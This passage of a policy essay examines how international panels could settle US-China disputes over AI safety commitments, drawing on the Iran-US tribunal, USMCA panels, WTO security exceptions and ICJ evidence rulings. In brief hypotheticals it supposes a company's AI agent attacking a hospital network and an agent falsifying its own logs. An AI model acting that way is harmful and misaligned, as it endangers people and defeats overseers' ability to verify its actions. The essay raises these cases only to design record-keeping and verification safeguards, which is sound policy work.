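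The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal has been much slower with claims between the two governments than with private claims. It heard the largest intergovernmental claim in 2019 and, according to Mondaq, was still deliberating as tension between the countries rose again. It also ordered the United States in 2020 to pay about $29 million and return some Iranian property, including a Stradivarius violin. It is unclear whether Washington has complied, and there is no security account to pay awards to Iran. Yet Iran apparently still finds the tribunal useful. Iranian state media report that it filed a new claim in early 2026 over the American strikes of June 2025. The next war began at about the same time, on 28 February according to CNA's *Iran seeks US$290 billion in damages against the US* (2026).

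An AI agreement could set up a similar account to cover accidents. Each government, or its AI companies, would deposit money with a bank in a third country, and a panel could order payment to a damaged hospital or water utility. But the account would not help a complaining state that mainly wanted an explanation or wanted a company to withdraw a model.

### Panels of three and five

States more often appoint a panel for a single dispute. The 2020 trade agreement between Canada, Mexico and the United States (USMCA) has unusually detailed rules for this, which appear in Global Affairs Canada's *Canada-United States-Mexico Agreement (CUSMA)*. A general panel has five members unless the two sides agree on three. The two sides have 15 days to agree on a chair. If they fail, a government selected by lot chooses the chair, who may not be one of its own citizens.

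Each government then picks two panellists who are citizens of the other country. This reverses the usual practice and requires each government to find people on the other side whose judgment it trusts. The chair has the deciding vote if the other four split evenly. Panellists may publish separate views, but the report cannot reveal who held them.

These rules were partly a response to a failure under NAFTA, the previous agreement. According to the Congressional Research Service's *USMCA* (2020), the United States prevented a panel from forming in a sugar dispute with Mexico. The governments had no agreed list of panellists, and the United States argued that the appointment rules could not work without one. No general NAFTA panel met after 2000. Under the USMCA, a missing list is no longer supposed to stop a panel, and if the responding state refuses to join the draw, the complaining state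 makes the choice. The Congressional Research Service found that a state could still obstruct a panel, because the agreement does not specify who conducts the draw.

In practice the governments have cooperated. The Trade Agreements Secretariat's *Chapter 31 (Dispute Settlement) Disputes* lists five general panels requested from 2021 to 2023, four of which had three members. The two sides agreed on the chair in every case but one. The exception was a dispute over Mexico's measures on genetically engineered corn, in which the United States won the draw.

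The general panels are slow, though. A case lasts about 290 days even without delays: 75 for consultations, up to 35 for appointments, 150 for the panel's first report and 30 for its final one.

Reversed nationality would be harder to use between the United States and China. A Chinese citizen who ruled against China on a security matter might suffer for it at home, and an American who ruled against the United States might lose government work. Keeping the votes anonymous would help on a panel of five but not much on a panel of three, where outsiders could probably guess how each member voted.

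### A panel for one workplace

The USMCA also provides for rapid response panels, which decide whether workers at a single factory, mine or office can organise freely. Between Mexico and the United States the procedure runs as follows:

1. The complaining state asks the responding state to review the workplace. The responding state has 10 days to accept and 45 days from the request to finish.
2. If the complaint remains unresolved, the agreement's secretariat draws three panellists by lot within three working days. One comes from an American list, one from a Mexican list and one from a joint list of people from neither country.
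3. The panel takes up to five working days to check that the complaint is complete, then asks to visit the workplace. If the responding state does not answer within seven working days, it counts as having refused.
4. If the responding state consents, the visit takes place within 30 days of the request. The panel cannot go without consent, but it takes a refusal into account.
5. The panel rules within 30 days of the visit.

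Neither government chooses a panellist for a particular case, so neither can stall by leaving a seat empty. But the first case showed that a panel can take months to rule that it cannot decide a complaint. In 2023 the United States complained about the San Martín mine in Mexico. *First Rapid Response Labor Panel Begins Work under USMCA* (2023) sets out Mexico's two objections, that the events predated the agreement and that the mine was not a workplace the procedure covered. In April 2024, after eight months, the panel ruled that it had no jurisdiction, which Kelley Drye's *Mexico prevails in first USMCA RRM panel decision* counts as a Mexican victory.

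Later panels took longer. El Economista's *Paneles laborales perfilan retrasos de casi dos años* (2026) reports that panels were planned to last about 60 days, but San Martín took 248 days and the next two cases took 492 and 461. Three more panels, requested in December 2024, were still unfinished in August 2026. Graciela Bensusán, a labour specialist who has sat on two of the panels, blames the volume of written filings, the official translations and the difficulty of scheduling a visit. Resignations probably also caused delays, since the Trade Agreements Secretariat records replacement panellists in three of the five rapid response cases it lists.

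Only about one complaint in eight under the USMCA's rapid response labour mechanism has reached a panel, because the governments resolve most of them earlier. Infobae's *México, el único "acusado" del T-MEC* (2026) counts 48 complaints up to July 2026, all against Mexico. A complaint about an American workplace is much harder to bring because it first requires a decision by the American labour authorities. The negotiators intended this imbalance, because Mexico had lower wages and many unions that served employers. China would surely reject such terms, so an AI version of the mechanism would need the same conditions for both states.

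The narrow subject makes this design attractive for AI. A panel could examine one model or one data centre without judging the responding state's whole policy, and an adverse finding would mainly embarrass a company. When the secretariat draws the panel, it should also draw a substitute for every seat, so that a resignation delays the case by a day instead of months. The agreement should also specify the panel's languages, since the panel could otherwise spend weeks waiting for translations of an agent's logs.

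| Panel | Members | Deciding vote | How a party can stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran–US Claims Tribunal, all members | Three from each side, three from other countries | Any two of the three third-country members, if the two sides split | Challenge a judge; withdraw its own judges |
| Iran–US chamber | One from each group | The third-country member | The same |
| USMCA general panel of five | A chair, and two members chosen by each side from the other's citizens | The chair | Dispute who conducts the draw; refuse to agree on experts |
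| USMCA general panel of three | A chair, and one member chosen by each side | The chair | The same |
| USMCA rapid response panel | One drawn from each side's list, one from the joint list | The member from the joint list | Contest jurisdiction; bury the panel in filings |

### What Washington and Beijing have accepted

In 1984 Nicaragua sued the United States at the ICJ for mining its harbours and supporting armed rebels. The United States argued that a court could not handle an armed conflict still in progress. When the ICJ decided it could hear the case, the United States withdrew from the proceedings, and in October 1985 it ended its acceptance of compulsory jurisdiction. In the letter ending it, quoted in a law blog's anniversary post, *On October 7* (2010), Secretary of State George Shultz wrote that the United States had accepted the court's jurisdiction in 1946 expecting that "other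 states would soon act similarly", but fewer than a third had done so. The administration also complained that other states had sued the United States three times under this system, but the United States had never used it successfully.

The United States did not abandon the International Court of Justice (ICJ) entirely. At about the same time, it agreed with Italy to send the court a dispute over an American-owned factory. But in 2018, after Iran used a 1955 friendship treaty to sue it over sanctions, the United States announced that it would leave that treaty.

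China has kept further away from the ICJ, and its present government has never accepted the court's compulsory jurisdiction. In 2013 the Philippines began an arbitration under the law of the sea convention over Chinese claims in the South China Sea. China refused to take part and appointed no arbitrator, so Shunji Yanai, the president of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, filled the seats that the parties had not. In a position paper, China argued that the dispute was really about sovereignty over islands, which the convention does not cover. It added that the two governments had agreed to negotiate, and that in 2006 it had excluded disputes over maritime boundaries, as the convention allows.

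The arbitrators treated China's paper as an objection to their jurisdiction, so they considered its arguments even though China did not attend. In July 2016 they ruled mostly for the Philippines, and China declared the award null and void. Chinese officials also attacked the panel because Yanai, the appointing official, is Japanese. China could have had some influence over the panel's make-up by naming an arbitrator. Even so, an AI agreement should name an appointing official whose nationality neither side can use to attack the panel.

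Both governments have been willing to use trade panels. In September 2020 a World Trade Organization (WTO) panel upheld China's complaint over extra American duties on some $250 billion of goods (Space War, *WTO faults US over Trump's China tariffs*, 2020). The United States answered that the WTO was "completely inadequate" for holding China to account (Space War, *WTO 'completely inadequate' on China trade violations*, 2020). The United States then appealed to the Appellate Body, which could not hear the case because Washington had blocked new appointments until too few members remained.

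At the meeting described in WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026), 132 members proposed for the 102nd time to start filling the Appellate Body's vacancies, and the United States again refused. It objects that the body created rights and obligations that governments had never agreed to, and claims to have found 56 examples between 2000 and 2019. China has joined a substitute arrangement in which arbitrators hear appeals between participating members, and has recently pursued a case against Türkiye over electric vehicles. It is therefore willing to let outsiders make binding decisions about trade, even though it refused to accept one about territory in the South China Sea.

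China has also backed the International Organization for Mediation, which opened in Hong Kong in October 2025 and handles disputes without imposing a result. When the founding states signed its convention in May 2025, Foreign Minister Wang Yi presented mediation as a way to move beyond the idea that one side must lose. China's foreign ministry commissioner in Hong Kong described the country's support as a contribution to peaceful dispute settlement, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *International Organization for Mediation Hosts First Anniversary Celebration* (2026).

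By IOMed's first anniversary, 48 states had signed or joined its convention and 18 were full contracting states, according to Xinhua's *Hong Kong-based IOMed marks 1st anniversary* (2026). The United States is not among them. The organisation wants governments to treat mediation as a "primary means" of settlement, as The Standard's *IOMed achieves growth in membership and successful mediation cases* reports, but the settled cases it has described are commercial. One is a shipping dispute between a Chinese company and a Singaporean one, according to The Standard's *HK mediation body sets sights on space economy* (2026). Washington is unlikely to take an AI dispute to a body that China hosts and leads. It might accept mediation by a third country, but Beijing would be just as free to refuse a settlement.

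### Clauses that keep security away from judges

AI safety commitments are partly about trade and partly about security, and governments often write treaties so that judges cannot rule on security. The usual model is Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the WTO's main treaty on goods. It lets a government withhold any information if the government considers that disclosure would harm its essential security interests. A government may also take any action it considers necessary to protect those interests, if the action concerns nuclear materials or military supplies, or if there is a war or "other emergency in international relations".

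The difficulty is in the words "it considers". If the government's own opinion is enough, a panel has nothing to decide. WTO panels have rejected that reading since 2019:

- *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019). Russia had restricted Ukrainian goods crossing its territory. The panel held that it could decide for itself whether an emergency existed. The government could then judge what was necessary, if it acted in good faith and the measure had a plausible connection to the emergency. Russia won, because its relations with Ukraine had plainly been an emergency since 2014.
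- *Saudi Arabia – Intellectual Property Rights* (2020). Saudi Arabia had cut ties with Qatar. The panel accepted measures that kept a Qatari broadcaster from hiring Saudi lawyers. It did not accept Saudi Arabia's failure to prosecute a pirate broadcaster, which had nothing to do with the emergency.
- *United States – Steel and Aluminium Products* (2022). China and three other members challenged American tariffs in separate cases. The panels found that a world surplus of steel was not an emergency of the required kind.
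- *United States – Origin Marking* (2022). The United States had required labels on Hong Kong goods to give their origin as China. The panel found that the tension over Hong Kong was not serious enough either.

The United States, though not a party to the first case, had supported Russia's argument. It rejected the 2022 rulings, arguing that WTO panels have no authority to review a member's security decisions. It appealed them to the Appellate Body, which still had no members. When China complained in December 2022 about American export controls on advanced chips, the United States replied that these too were security matters that the WTO could not review. China did not request a panel in the next two years.

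The panels' reading seems better. The drafters listed the circumstances in which a government may act, and the list would be pointless if nobody could check whether those circumstances existed. But a government that wants more freedom can leave such a list out of a treaty. The USMCA's security clause has no such list, so a panel applying it could examine little except good faith.

Under the law of the sea convention, a state may exclude disputes over military activities in advance, as China did in 2006, but the tribunal decides whether an activity is military. The South China Sea arbitrators declined to rule on a standoff between Philippine marines and Chinese ships because it was military, but ruled on China's construction of artificial islands because China had publicly insisted that its purpose was civilian. An AI company's marketing could similarly allow a tribunal to rule on a dispute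 over its model. A government that has promoted a model as a civilian product would struggle to call it a military system after a complaint.

### What would be left of an AI commitment

Suppose China and the United States agreed to notify each other of serious AI incidents within a day, and copied Article XXI into the agreement. The first part of the clause would let the responding state withhold logs, test results and perhaps even the fact that an incident had happened. The second part would be narrower, because an accident at a civilian company in peacetime is not an international emergency. On the WTO panels' reading, a government could not easily use that part to excuse a missing notice, though it probably could if the agreement used the USMCA's wording instead.

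Any broad exception fits badly in an agreement whose whole purpose is security. The Chemical Weapons Convention has no general security exception. It protects secrets through managed access, and a state that believes its supreme interests are at risk can leave on 90 days' notice. Leaving is public and costly, so governments use such clauses sparingly. Washington and Beijing may nevertheless insist on an exception, in which case they could agree in an annex that it does not apply to a few narrow questions:

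- whether one government sent a notice, and at what time;
- whether it answered a complaint by the deadline;
- whether a company preserved the records that the complaint identified;
- whether a model file matches a digital fingerprint that the company registered earlier;
- whether a training run used more computing power than an agreed limit.

A panel or a neutral expert could answer the first two questions from the messages themselves. The other three require access to a company's records, but the expert could give a short answer and keep the records secret. Both governments would have consented to these questions before they knew whom the answers would hurt. However, the answers would settle less of the dispute. A matching fingerprint would identify the model that attacked a hospital but would not show whether an official had ordered the attack.

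A state should also have to meet some formal requirements to invoke the exception. In 2008 the ICJ ruled on a treaty that let France refuse legal assistance to Djibouti if France considered that providing it would harm French security. The court left France wide discretion but held that it had broken the treaty by giving no reasons for its refusal. An AI agreement could require a minister to sign the refusal, explain it in general terms and specify which of the panel's questions it covers. The panel would then decide the remaining questions.

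### Lawyers, specialists and clearances

A panel of international lawyers could interpret a promise to notify "serious" incidents, but it would need help to read an AI agent's logs. The USMCA lets a general panel consult outside experts only if both governments agree, which gives the responding state a veto. WTO panels do not need that consent. The arbitrators in the South China Sea case appointed their own specialists, including experts on coral reefs and navigation. A panel that hears AI disputes should also be able to appoint experts without the consent of both governments.

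Specialists can also sit on the panel. The court of arbitration for the Indus dams reserves a seat for an engineer. The law of the sea convention allows panels of five specialists for disputes over subjects such as fisheries, pollution and marine research. If the parties wish, such a panel can make conclusive findings of fact without ruling on the law.

If a panel of three has one AI specialist, that person will in effect decide every technical question, because the other two cannot check the work. If each government picks a lawyer and a specialist, the two specialists may support the governments that chose them, and a lawyer in the chair would have to settle a technical argument they could not follow. A better panel of five would have one lawyer from each side, a third-country lawyer in the chair, and two third-country specialists drawn by lot from a joint list. The three third-country members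 could form a majority, and two of them would understand the evidence.

Security clearance is the hardest condition to meet. The United States normally gives clearances only to its own citizens, and nobody is likely to hold both an American and a Chinese clearance. If each case required fresh vetting, either government could block a panel by dragging out the vetting for months, the same problem NAFTA had with its missing list.

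The two governments could instead vet everyone when they draw up the joint list. They would have a fixed period to object, and could object later only because of new facts. The people on the list would promise secrecy under the law of a host country willing to prosecute them for breaking that promise.

Even with advance vetting, neither China nor the United States would let a panellist from the other country into its military laboratories. The two third-country specialists could instead examine the restricted material and give all five members the same written answers. The complaining state would then have to trust two people it had approved years earlier, and the panel would have to decide how much weight to give answers that three of its members could not check.

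## Deciding when one side holds the evidence

A panel may have to decide a case without seeing the evidence that would settle it. International courts normally start by placing the burden of proof on whoever asserts a fact. If a state complains that a company's AI agent shut down one of its hospitals but can't prove it, the claim fails, even if the agent's logs would have proved it. This rule spares governments from having to disprove every accusation. But it favours a responding state that controls the logs, because that state can win by withholding them.

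The standard of proof, a separate matter, is how sure the judges must be before they accept a fact. Many national courts ask in civil cases whether a claim is more likely true than not, and in criminal cases whether any reasonable doubt remains. The ICJ's statute sets no standard, and in 2003 Judge Rosalyn Higgins criticised her colleagues for not stating one. A government that doesn't know the standard can't tell how much it risks by staying silent.

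The ICJ has eased the burden of proof for facts that a claimant could hardly prove. In 2010, in a case between Guinea and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, it held that a claimant should not normally have to prove that officials had failed to follow a procedure, because officials who followed it can usually produce the paperwork. The same reasoning would apply when a state is accused of failing to send a warning about AI, since the complaining state can't easily prove that no warning came, but a responding state that sent one can show the message. It is much harder to decide what an AI system did, or who knew about it.

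### Mines in the Corfu Channel

On 22 October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and 44 sailors died. Britain argued mainly that two Yugoslav warships had laid the mines with Albania's help. A naval officer named Kovacic testified that he had seen mines loaded onto two Yugoslav vessels at the port of Sibenik. The International Court of Justice (1949) sent two experts to Sibenik to check, but decided that his evidence did not prove who had laid the mines. It held that so serious a charge needed more certainty, and it never found out who had laid them.

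Britain won on a narrower claim, that Albania had known about the mines and had not warned the ships. The court refused to presume that a state knows everything that happens in its territory, and it did not shift the burden of proof to Albania. But a victim can't collect evidence inside another state's borders, so the judges allowed Britain "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence". Those inferences still had to leave no room for reasonable doubt.

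Some of the evidence came from Albania's own behaviour. It had watched the channel closely and fired towards British cruisers that May. When British minesweepers found the minefield in November, Albania protested about the ships but not the mines. It also did not investigate the explosions, although Greece had immediately set up an inquiry into them.

The court's experts then tested whether Albanian lookouts could have missed the minelaying. On a moonless night, they sent a blacked-out 27-metre boat past a lookout post at a monastery, and observers could see it up to about 1,900 metres away. The minelayers would have needed at least two hours and come within about 500 metres of the coast. The court held Albania responsible by eleven votes to five. Judge Zoričić, dissenting, objected that the court knew neither the date of the minelaying nor the weather, and that an inexperienced new government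 might behave oddly for innocent reasons.

A panel on AI could run a similar test. Suppose a company's agent attacked a hospital for three days, and the company claims it never noticed. Engineers could replay the attack against a copy of the company's monitoring system and see whether an alarm went off. This would show what the company probably knew, but the panel would need further evidence that the government knew too.

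Britain also withheld evidence in the case, refusing the court's request for certain naval orders on grounds of secrecy. The judges drew no conclusion against Britain, because they could assess the ships' passage from how the crews had behaved. Refusing to produce a document doesn't prove much when other evidence covers the same point.

Britain had swept the channel in November without Albania's consent, arguing that it had to secure the mines before anyone removed them. The court unanimously found that this violated Albanian sovereignty. It reasoned that a right to seize evidence abroad would in practice belong to the most powerful states. But it treated Albania's failure to act after the explosions as an extenuating circumstance, and it relied on what the minesweepers had found. A government that hacked into a foreign company's servers to copy an agent's logs would likewise probably be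 acting unlawfully, but it might hope that a panel would use the logs anyway. A duty to preserve records once a complaint is made would reduce the temptation to hack.

### The minutes of Serbia's defence council

Bosnia brought a case accusing Serbia of genocide during the war of 1992–95, and much depended on what the leaders in Belgrade had known and ordered. The minutes of their Supreme Defence Council might have shown this. Belgrade had given them to the UN war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, but Bosnia had only a version with passages blacked out.

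According to a press report reproduced in Memoria.cat's *Srebrenica, la vergonya d'Europa*, the tribunal's prosecutors needed two years of talks, court orders and diplomatic pressure to get the minutes. Lawyers involved said that Serbian officials formally cited national security but were open about wanting passages removed to protect their country's case at the ICJ.

Bosnia asked the ICJ to obtain unedited copies. The court declined, saying it already had enough evidence, as Bosnia's representative Sakib Softic recalls in IWPR's *Could Key Records Have Altered ICJ Ruling?*. In February 2007 it ruled that Serbia had failed to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica, but that Bosnia had not proved that Serbia committed it or was complicit in it. The judges mentioned Bosnia's suggestion that they might draw their own conclusions from the missing passages, but they did not draw any.

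The *Dissenting Opinion of Vice-President Al-Khasawneh* (2007) argued that the full minutes could reasonably have been expected to clarify the central questions of intent and responsibility. Article 49 of the court's statute lets the court call for documents and formally note any refusal. In his view, Serbia's refusal should have either shifted the burden of proof or allowed freer use of inference, as the court had allowed Britain in the *Corfu Channel* case.

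He was surely right that the court should have asked. The request would have taken little effort, since another court in the same city already had the minutes, and the answer mattered to the gravest charge. It is less clear that the blacked-out passages alone could have supported a finding of genocide, because outsiders didn't know what they contained. By not asking, the majority avoided deciding what a refusal would mean. An AI agreement could prevent this by requiring the panel either to request any specific record that bears on a central issue or to explain in writing why it won't.

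### Requests for information in trade cases

Trade panels have firmer rules. In the late 1990s Brazil complained that Canada was subsidising exports of regional aircraft, partly through loans from a state lender, the Export Development Corporation. One loan had gone to an airline that the case documents call ASA. Only the Canadian side knew the loan's terms, and Canada refused to give them to the panel.

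The panel accepted that it might have to draw an adverse inference when a party withholds evidence that only it possesses. But it found that Brazil had not shown enough to justify one here, because Brazil had not tried to show that the loan was cheaper than a commercial loan.

Brazil appealed. Canada argued that the panel had no right even to ask for the information until Brazil had made a *prima facie* case, meaning enough evidence to win if the other side gave no answer. The WTO's Appellate Body rejected that argument in its 1999 report. Under the rules, a member "should respond promptly and fully" to a panel's request, and the Appellate Body read "should" as a duty. Otherwise, any government could take control of the fact-finding by refusing to answer. The Appellate Body also confirmed that a panel may draw inferences from a refusal.

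Canada still won this part of the case, even though it had a duty to answer and did not. The Appellate Body found no legal error in the panel's decision not to draw the inference, according to *Dispute Settlement*, a Canadian government summary. When a panel can choose whether to draw an inference, a government with damaging records has good reason to risk not answering.

### Facts known only to the authorities

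The European Court of Human Rights puts more pressure on governments. If a person enters police custody healthy and comes out injured, only the police may know what happened. The court therefore presumes that the authorities are responsible, and the government must provide a satisfactory explanation. The court formally requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, but it accepts that this proof can come from "sufficiently strong, clear and concordant inferences".

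Mackic (2017) notes in *Proving discriminatory violence at the European Court of Human Rights* that the court has two rules for the burden of proof. Under the traditional rule, the applicant must prove the claim. A handbook from OMCT, the World Organisation Against Torture, shows that the court can respond in two ways when a government won't cooperate. In *Akkum v. Turkey* it shifted the burden, so the government would lose unless it explained the deaths. In *Timurtaş v. Turkey* it drew an inference from the government's failure to cooperate and weighed that inference with the other evidence.

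In the *Timurtaş* case, decided in 2000, a father whose son had disappeared produced a photocopy of what looked like a military police report recording the son's arrest. The government disputed the copy but would not show the judges the document that it said really had the reference number on the photocopy, because that document was secret. The court concluded that the photocopy was genuine. A complaining state with a leaked fragment of an AI agent's log could likewise argue that the fragment was genuine if the responding state called it a forgery but refused to show the original.

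The European court has applied similar reasoning to a dispute between states. Georgia accused Russia of ordering mass expulsions of Georgians in 2006, and Russia withheld the police circulars said to contain the orders, calling them state secrets. In 2014 the court held that Russia had breached its duty to cooperate and presumed that Georgia's account of the circulars was credible.

These cases are easier than most AI disputes would be. In a custody case, both sides usually agree that the government was holding the person. In an AI dispute, the panel would first need a comparable fact, such as proof that the attack came from one of the company's accounts. Without such a link, shifting the burden of proof would force a government to disprove an accusation that might have nothing to do with it. States under the European court's jurisdiction have also accepted a duty to cooperate with its investigations,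 which neither the United States nor China has done for AI.

### Why silence can look like guilt

A government may have reason to show its records even if no court orders it to. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently published the argument for this in 1981, originally about sellers who know more than buyers about the quality of their goods. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) explains how it applies to companies. The company with the best news discloses it. The audience then knows that the silent companies have worse news, so the one with the second-best news gains by disclosing too, and so on until all have disclosed.

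The same reasoning can apply to a limit on training runs. Suppose five states have used 60, 70, 80, 90 and 110 per cent of the permitted computing power, and outsiders assume each silent state has used the average for all silent states.

1. The state at 60 per cent shows its records, because the average for all five is 82.
2. The average for the silent states rises to 87.5, so the state at 70 per cent also does better by disclosing.
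3. The average rises to about 93, and the state at 80 per cent discloses.
4. Only the states at 90 and 110 per cent are left, with an average of 100, so the state at 90 per cent discloses to avoid looking worse than it is.
5. The remaining silent state must be the one that broke the limit.

The argument that the holder of evidence will disclose it without an ordered inspection depends on several conditions. A Duke University (2025) lecture names two: everyone knows that the holder has the information, and disclosing it costs nothing. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* adds that laws against fraud must be strong enough to keep disclosures truthful.

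AI disputes might meet none of the three conditions. A company may have deleted its logs or never passed them to its government, so the government might be silent only because it has nothing to show. An agent or an employee may have falsified the logs. The most serious problem is that disclosure can harm an innocent state. The state at 60 per cent might have a training method that its rivals want to copy, or a military project that it wants to keep secret. If it stays silent for that reason, the first step fails, and outsiders can no longer tell the careful states from the violator.

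### What a refusal is worth

Bayes' rule shows how much a refusal should change a panel's mind. It combines the probability of a breach before the refusal (the prior) with how often violators and compliant states refuse. Suppose the other evidence puts the chance of a breach at 20 per cent, violators refuse access 90 per cent of the time, and compliant states refuse 50 per cent of the time because they too have secrets. Then:

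P(breach, given refusal) = (0.20 × 0.90) ÷ (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.50) = 0.18 ÷ 0.58 ≈ 31%

Suppose there are 1,000 such disputes. In 200 of them, the responding state has broken its promise, and 180 of those states refuse to share the evidence. In the other 800, the state has kept its promise, but 400 refuse anyway. A panel that treated every refusal as an admission would be right 180 times and wrong 400 times.

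Now suppose a safer way to disclose evidence cuts the refusal rate among compliant states to 10 per cent, so that 80 of the 800 refuse. The violators still account for 180 refusals, now out of 260, so the chance that a refusing state is in breach rises to about 69 per cent. Refusal has become stronger evidence of a breach because fewer compliant states have a reason to refuse.

| How often compliant states refuse | Chance of breach after a refusal, if it was 20% before | If it was 50% before |
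|---|---|---|
| 50% | 31% | 64% |
| 25% | 47% | 78% |
| 10% | 69% | 90% |
| 2% | 92% | 98% |

These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody has measured how often compliant governments would refuse to show AI records. Violators would also adapt to the rule. If refusing had serious consequences, some would alter their records and then show them. If only 45 per cent of violators refused, while compliant states still refused 10 per cent of the time, the chance of a breach after a refusal would fall from 69 to 53 per cent. Panels therefore also need some protection against forged records.

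Still, a panel can learn little from a refusal unless the responding state had a safe way to comply. Almost any government would refuse if the complaining state demanded a full copy of a model's weights. But an innocent government has much less to fear from a neutral expert who offers to compare two files in a sealed room and report only whether they match, so a refusal of that offer deserves more weight. The panel should therefore record which methods it offered and the responding state's reasons for rejecting each.

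### Rules for an AI agreement

The first rule should be a duty to keep records, because a panel can't draw much from the absence of a log that nobody had to keep. The two governments would require their companies by law to keep a short list of records, and would keep the last item themselves:

- a digital fingerprint of each advanced model's weights, made when the company first uses the model, even internally;
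- the dates and computing power of each training run above an agreed size;
- agents' instructions and actions, with times and the accounts they used;
- the results of the safety tests named in the agreement;
- the times when staff noticed a serious incident and when they told the government;
- the time when the government received that report and whatever warning it sent on.

Companies could keep the logs for a year, or longer if a complaint is pending, since victims may take months to discover an intrusion. The EU's AI Act sets a minimum of six months for the automatic logs of high-risk systems, though it wasn't written for disputes between states.

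The company would also have to store the logs beyond its agents' control, unlike the message board in the Hugging Face incident. A daily fingerprint of the logs, deposited in a third country, would expose later tampering without revealing the contents. The fingerprint could not show that an entry was true when first written, so the traces on the victim's network would still matter.

The agreement should specify what happens if a record is missing or the responding state withholds it. Failing to keep a listed record would itself be a breach. The complaining state could then win on that point without proving what the record contained, just as the United States could prove that Russia had refused to convene New START's commission. If someone destroyed the record after the complaint, the panel would presume that it supported the complaining state's specific claim, unless the responding state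 showed otherwise.

When the record exists but the responding state won't show it, the panel would first offer at least two safe methods of disclosure. If the state rejected them all without a convincing reason, the panel would have to draw an inference from the refusal, so a state could no longer gamble successfully on silence, as Canada did. But the inference should cover only what the record would have shown. If a state withheld an agent's log, for example, the panel might find that the agent entered the hospital's network, but not that a minister ordered the attack.

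The complaining state should face the same rule. If it claims that an agent entered its hospital's network but won't let an expert see the traces, the panel should doubt the claim. Otherwise the agreement would expose only the responding state's secrets.

The certainty required should depend on how serious the finding is. Courts already do something like this. In 2007 the ICJ wanted "fully conclusive" evidence that Serbia had committed genocide, but for the duty to prevent it asked for a high level of certainty appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation. The European Court of Human Rights likewise links the level of persuasion to the facts, the allegation and the right at stake. An AI agreement could set out three levels:

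| Finding | Standard of proof | Effect of an unjustified refusal |
|---|---|---|
| A missing notice, answer or listed record | More likely than not | Can be enough on its own |
| A company's system caused the harm, or its government failed to take reasonable care | Clear and convincing evidence | Can complete a case that has independent support |
| Officials ordered an attack or deliberately deceived the other state | Fully conclusive evidence | Can support other strong evidence but never replace it |

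Lawyers don't agree on percentages for these standards. But if "more likely than not" means above 50 per cent and "clear and convincing" means roughly 75, the 69 per cent in the earlier example would meet only the first. With a prior of 50 per cent, the same refusal would raise the probability to 90 per cent and meet both. To reach 95 per cent from a prior of 20, a panel would need to know that only about one compliant state in a hundred would refuse, and no panel could know that about two governments with advanced military programmes.

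A high standard of proof for the gravest findings can leave real violations unproven. Judge Giovanni Bonello of the European Court of Human Rights complained in a separate opinion that requiring proof beyond reasonable doubt was "stunting European human rights protection" where people needed it most. He preferred the American approach to discrimination claims, in which the defendant can be required to justify its conduct once the claimant makes an arguable case. The same worry applies to AI, because a government that planned an attack would also be the best prepared to hide it.

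But a wrong finding that one nuclear-armed state had deliberately attacked another could be disastrous, so the higher standard of proof is worth keeping for that finding. The panel could still rule against a secretive government on the lesser findings and order it to fix the safeguards, which would protect other hospitals even if nobody learned who ordered the attack.

### Fishing for secrets

A rival could use these rules to try to obtain secrets. It could file a weakly supported complaint, demand records about a competitor's best model, and treat any refusal as evidence of guilt. Canada raised a milder version of this concern in 2001, when Brazil brought another aircraft case and asked for information early. Canada replied that the request was premature and unclear, and that much of the information was commercially sensitive. But Brazil's suspicions had some basis, since the panel found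 in 2002 that some of Canada's financing deals were prohibited export subsidies.

Panels need a threshold for complaints, and the responding state should not apply it. The Appellate Body was right to reject Canada's claim that a complaining state must nearly prove its case before a panel may ask anything, because the state may need the missing information to prove it. But AI records are more sensitive than loan terms. A neutral official could require the complaining state to identify an incident, a date and a specific promise, and to show some evidence from its own side, such as traces on the hospital's network. A general suspicion of a rival's new model would not be enough.

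The calculation also supports such a threshold. If states complained on weak grounds and only one complaint in 20 were justified, only about 32 per cent of refusals would come from states in breach, even if just 10 per cent of compliant states refused. Weak complaints make every refusal less informative, including those in serious cases. The panel should therefore be free to draw no inference from a refusal to answer a reckless complaint, and to make the complaining state pay the costs.

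Putting narrow questions to a neutral expert would keep the logs secret, but a rival could still learn a lot from short answers if it asked enough questions. The answers to ten yes-or-no questions about training runs might show roughly how a company builds its models. A yearly limit on questions would help, with an exception for new incidents that cause real harm.

Such limits may satisfy a civilian company, whose secrets are mostly commercial and whose government has other reasons to want its agents under control, but they are unlikely to satisfy an army. Both Washington and Beijing would probably refuse to answer even a narrow question about a military system, whether or not they had broken a promise, so the panel could infer almost nothing from a refusal.

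## Hearings and technical proofs that protect secrets

A company that withholds its records from a panel is usually more worried about its rivals seeing them than about the panel seeing them. Lawyers have long dealt with this by limiting who may read the evidence. Physicists and computer scientists have looked for ways to answer one question about the evidence without anyone reading it. An AI dispute would probably need both approaches. Somebody has to read an agent's log to understand it, but a machine can check whether two model files match.

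### Confidential filings and outside experts

WTO panels let a party label evidence as business confidential information. The opposing government still receives all of it, but only named advisers may read it, and they promise in writing to use it only for that case. The panel that heard Brazil's first complaint about Canadian aircraft adopted such rules, but Canada considered them too weak and still withheld its loan terms.

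In the later disputes over subsidies to Airbus and Boeing, the panels added a stricter category for the most sensitive business information. Advisers could read this information only on isolated computers in locked rooms, and nobody employed by an aircraft manufacturer could be an outside adviser. But a WTO panel cannot punish a leak, so each side has to trust the other government to discipline its own people.

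Such rules would suit an AI company's incident reports, its test results and perhaps selected parts of its logs. They would protect training methods poorly, because a good engineer can remember a method after leaving the room. The American or Chinese advisers might also work on export controls or cyber operations in their normal jobs, where they could use what they learned.

Under a stricter method, an independent expert reads the material and gives everyone else only the conclusions. The arbitration rules of the World Intellectual Property Organization, a UN agency, allow a tribunal to appoint a "confidentiality advisor" for this purpose. The advisor can answer specific questions about a trade secret without showing it to the other party or the tribunal.

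Tribunals have tried or proposed similar arrangements for governments. In 2005, arbitrators in a maritime boundary dispute between Guyana and Suriname appointed Hans van Houtte, a Belgian law professor, who reviewed which passages Suriname could withhold from Dutch archive files that Guyana wanted to see. In 1997, the UN war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia suggested that a single judge could read Croatia's military files in private and then return them without keeping a copy in the court's records.

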